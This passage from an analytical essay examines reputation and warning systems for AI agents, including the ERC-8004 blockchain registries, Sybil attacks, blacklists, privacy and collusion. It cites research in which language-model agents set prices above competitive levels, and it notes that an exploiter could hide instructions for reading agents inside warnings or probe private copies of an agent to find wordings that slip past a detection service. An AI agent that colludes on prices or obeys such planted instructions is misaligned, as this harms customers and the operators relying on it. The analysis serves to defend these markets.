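*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) describes a public system for rating AI agents on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. It was proposed as a draft standard in August 2025 and has since gone into use on Ethereum and other chains. The specification on Ethereum's website describes three registries. One gives each agent an identity, another stores feedback from its clients, and the third stores the results of independent checks on its work.

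The specification leaves most of the theoretical problems unsolved. Anyone can register an agent, and owners can transfer identities, so an exploiter can either register a new identity or buy one with a good reputation. The specification states that "Sybil attacks are still possible" and leaves other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Clients review the agents that serve them, but those agents don't review clients, and clients don't have to register. A shopping agent might therefore use the registry to identify a dishonest shop, but a hotel's assistant couldn't use it to learn anything about Mark Hill.

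Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the registries on three chains from their launch until 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations with a valid file and at least one working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who showed signs of a coordinated Sybil attack | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

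Xiong and colleagues conclude that the reputation registry can't serve as a signal of trust in its current form. Besides the problem of fake reviewers, scores from different clients aren't comparable, and few reviews refer to a transaction that anybody can verify. Ethereum's results were better in one respect. Although most reviewers there looked suspicious, five out of six rated agents had at least one who didn't.

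Records on one chain also don't carry over to another. According to the forum post *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, there are about 200,000 registered agents on more than 23 chains. The post gives a first-hand example of an agent that runs on three chains and has a separate identity and score on each. Moving to another chain therefore lets a dishonest agent leave its bad ratings behind, but it also means an honest agent has to build up its reputation again.

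Payment systems collect more reliable evidence than reviews do, because a payment is harder to invent. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records the limits a user approved and the information each party saw. Such records could support a complaint about a dishonest seller. But the protocol doesn't settle who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

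Official standards are at an earlier stage. The US standards agency NIST published a draft paper on agent identity in February 2026, but Luitel notes that its first project would cover only agents inside organisations. It leaves for later the agents from untrusted outside sources, which are the ones a hotel's assistant has to deal with. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents acting for a user to keep a record of what they do, but would not expressly require companies to link their records of the same transaction.

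Many retailers have blocked outside shopping agents altogether, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*. This amounts to blacklisting every newcomer. The industry speakers Kahn quotes said companies were still negotiating liability for fraud one contract at a time, and one expected merchants to bear most of the risk in the meantime.

All of these schemes attach information to an agent, a user or a transaction. None is designed to circulate descriptions of tactics, the only one of the three kinds of information that remains useful after a change of name. The blockchain registry lets a reviewer attach a file that could contain such a description, but other agents would find it only by looking up the agent that used the tactic. Model developers could collect descriptions because they can see the same tactic in many customers' conversations, but they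 would have to share them with competitors to protect a market where agents run on different models.

### False reports and wrongly barred customers

A shared record gives dishonest people something to threaten others with. Mark Hill can tell the hotel's assistant that he will leave a terrible review unless it takes 20 dollars off the bill. The assistant may agree if its operator has told it to protect the hotel's rating. People sometimes give in to this pressure without being threatened. Friedman and Resnick report that after a mix-up, an eBay seller sent a buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked him not to leave a negative comment. They also suggest that eBay users often kept quiet about bad deals for fear of a bad review in return, so a record may contain too few complaints as well as too many.

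Requiring proof of payment makes false reviews more expensive, but an exploiter can pay itself from another account and lose only the transaction fee. The blockchain registry lets reviewers withdraw their feedback and lets anyone attach a reply, such as evidence of a refund. But the reviewed agent can't delete a false review, and a buyer's software that uses only the average score ignores replies.

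Blacklists also catch innocent people. Suppose one in 1,000 hotel guests is an exploiter, and a shared list includes 90 percent of exploiters and 1 percent of honest guests. Among 100,000 guests, the list bars 90 exploiters and 999 honest people, so about 92 percent of those on it have done nothing wrong. A guest wrongly barred by one hotel can stay elsewhere, but if every hotel uses the same list, the guest may not find a room at all. Exploiters can also return under new names, which honest guests may not think to do, so over time the list may consist increasingly of honest people.

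Shorter penalties reduce the harm. In Friedman and Resnick's model, traders who can't change their names need only refuse to cooperate with an offender for one period. Even if mistakes occur in 1 percent of deals, the traders still get at least 98 percent of the possible gains. But a short ban works only if the exploiter can't get a new name. If names are cheap, even a permanent ban costs the exploiter no more than the price of a new one.

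Warnings about tactics can do similar damage. Some guests do have the manager's approval for a discount, and an assistant that has read about Mark Hill's trick may refuse them too. A hotel can prevent this by having the assistant look up the approval in the booking system, which would also have stopped Hill without any warning. Operators should also treat warnings with suspicion, because an exploiter could submit one that contains hidden instructions for the agents that read it.

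### Privacy and collusion

A name that carries a reputation also lets others track its owner. Someone who uses the same identity with hotels, pharmacies and lenders gives anyone with access to the shared record a detailed picture of their life. Luitel recommends that the reference number for an agent's task expire soon and be visible only to the companies involved in it. This protects the user, but a number that expires after one purchase can't carry a reputation to the next. Friedman and Resnick's certified pseudonyms are a compromise that gives a person one lasting name among hotels and an unrelated one among pharmacies.

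Sellers can also misuse a warning channel. Suppose the traveller tells one hotel that she could pay 175 dollars if necessary, and its assistant passes this on to the others. She will then struggle to get a room for 160 dollars anywhere in town, although she has cheated nobody. Hotels could also blacklist guests who bargain hard, or use warnings to agree on what counts as an unreasonably low offer. Language-model agents may collude readily. Lei and colleagues cite research in which such agents set prices above the competitive level even without a communication channel.

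An independent warning service could reduce this risk by accepting only reports of confirmed losses and the tactics behind them, and rejecting information about prices, budgets or refused offers. Some cases would still be hard to judge, such as a guest who asks for a cheap room in 200 separate chat windows. She hasn't lied, and hotels that warn each other about her might be protecting themselves against resampling or punishing her for shopping around.

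### Practice that no record shows

Shared records begin with the first attempt on a deployed agent. An exploiter that has already queried a private copy thousands of times and discarded every tactic that failed has no bad ratings and is on no blacklist. Its first recorded attempt may succeed. Warnings can then reduce how often it reuses that tactic, but they don't make the private search more expensive or reveal it.

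An exploiter can also use the warnings. If a service sends descriptions of tactics to 10,000 operators, the exploiter can register as one of them, add each description to the instructions of its private copy, and look for a wording that still works. Other exploiters may learn new tactics from the descriptions and try them on agents whose operators haven't acted on the warning yet.

The service can keep the descriptions secret by checking conversations itself and telling operators only whether a message looks suspicious. But it then sees every customer's messages, which worsens the privacy problem. An exploiter who opens an account as a hotel can still submit one wording after another until the service doesn't flag one.
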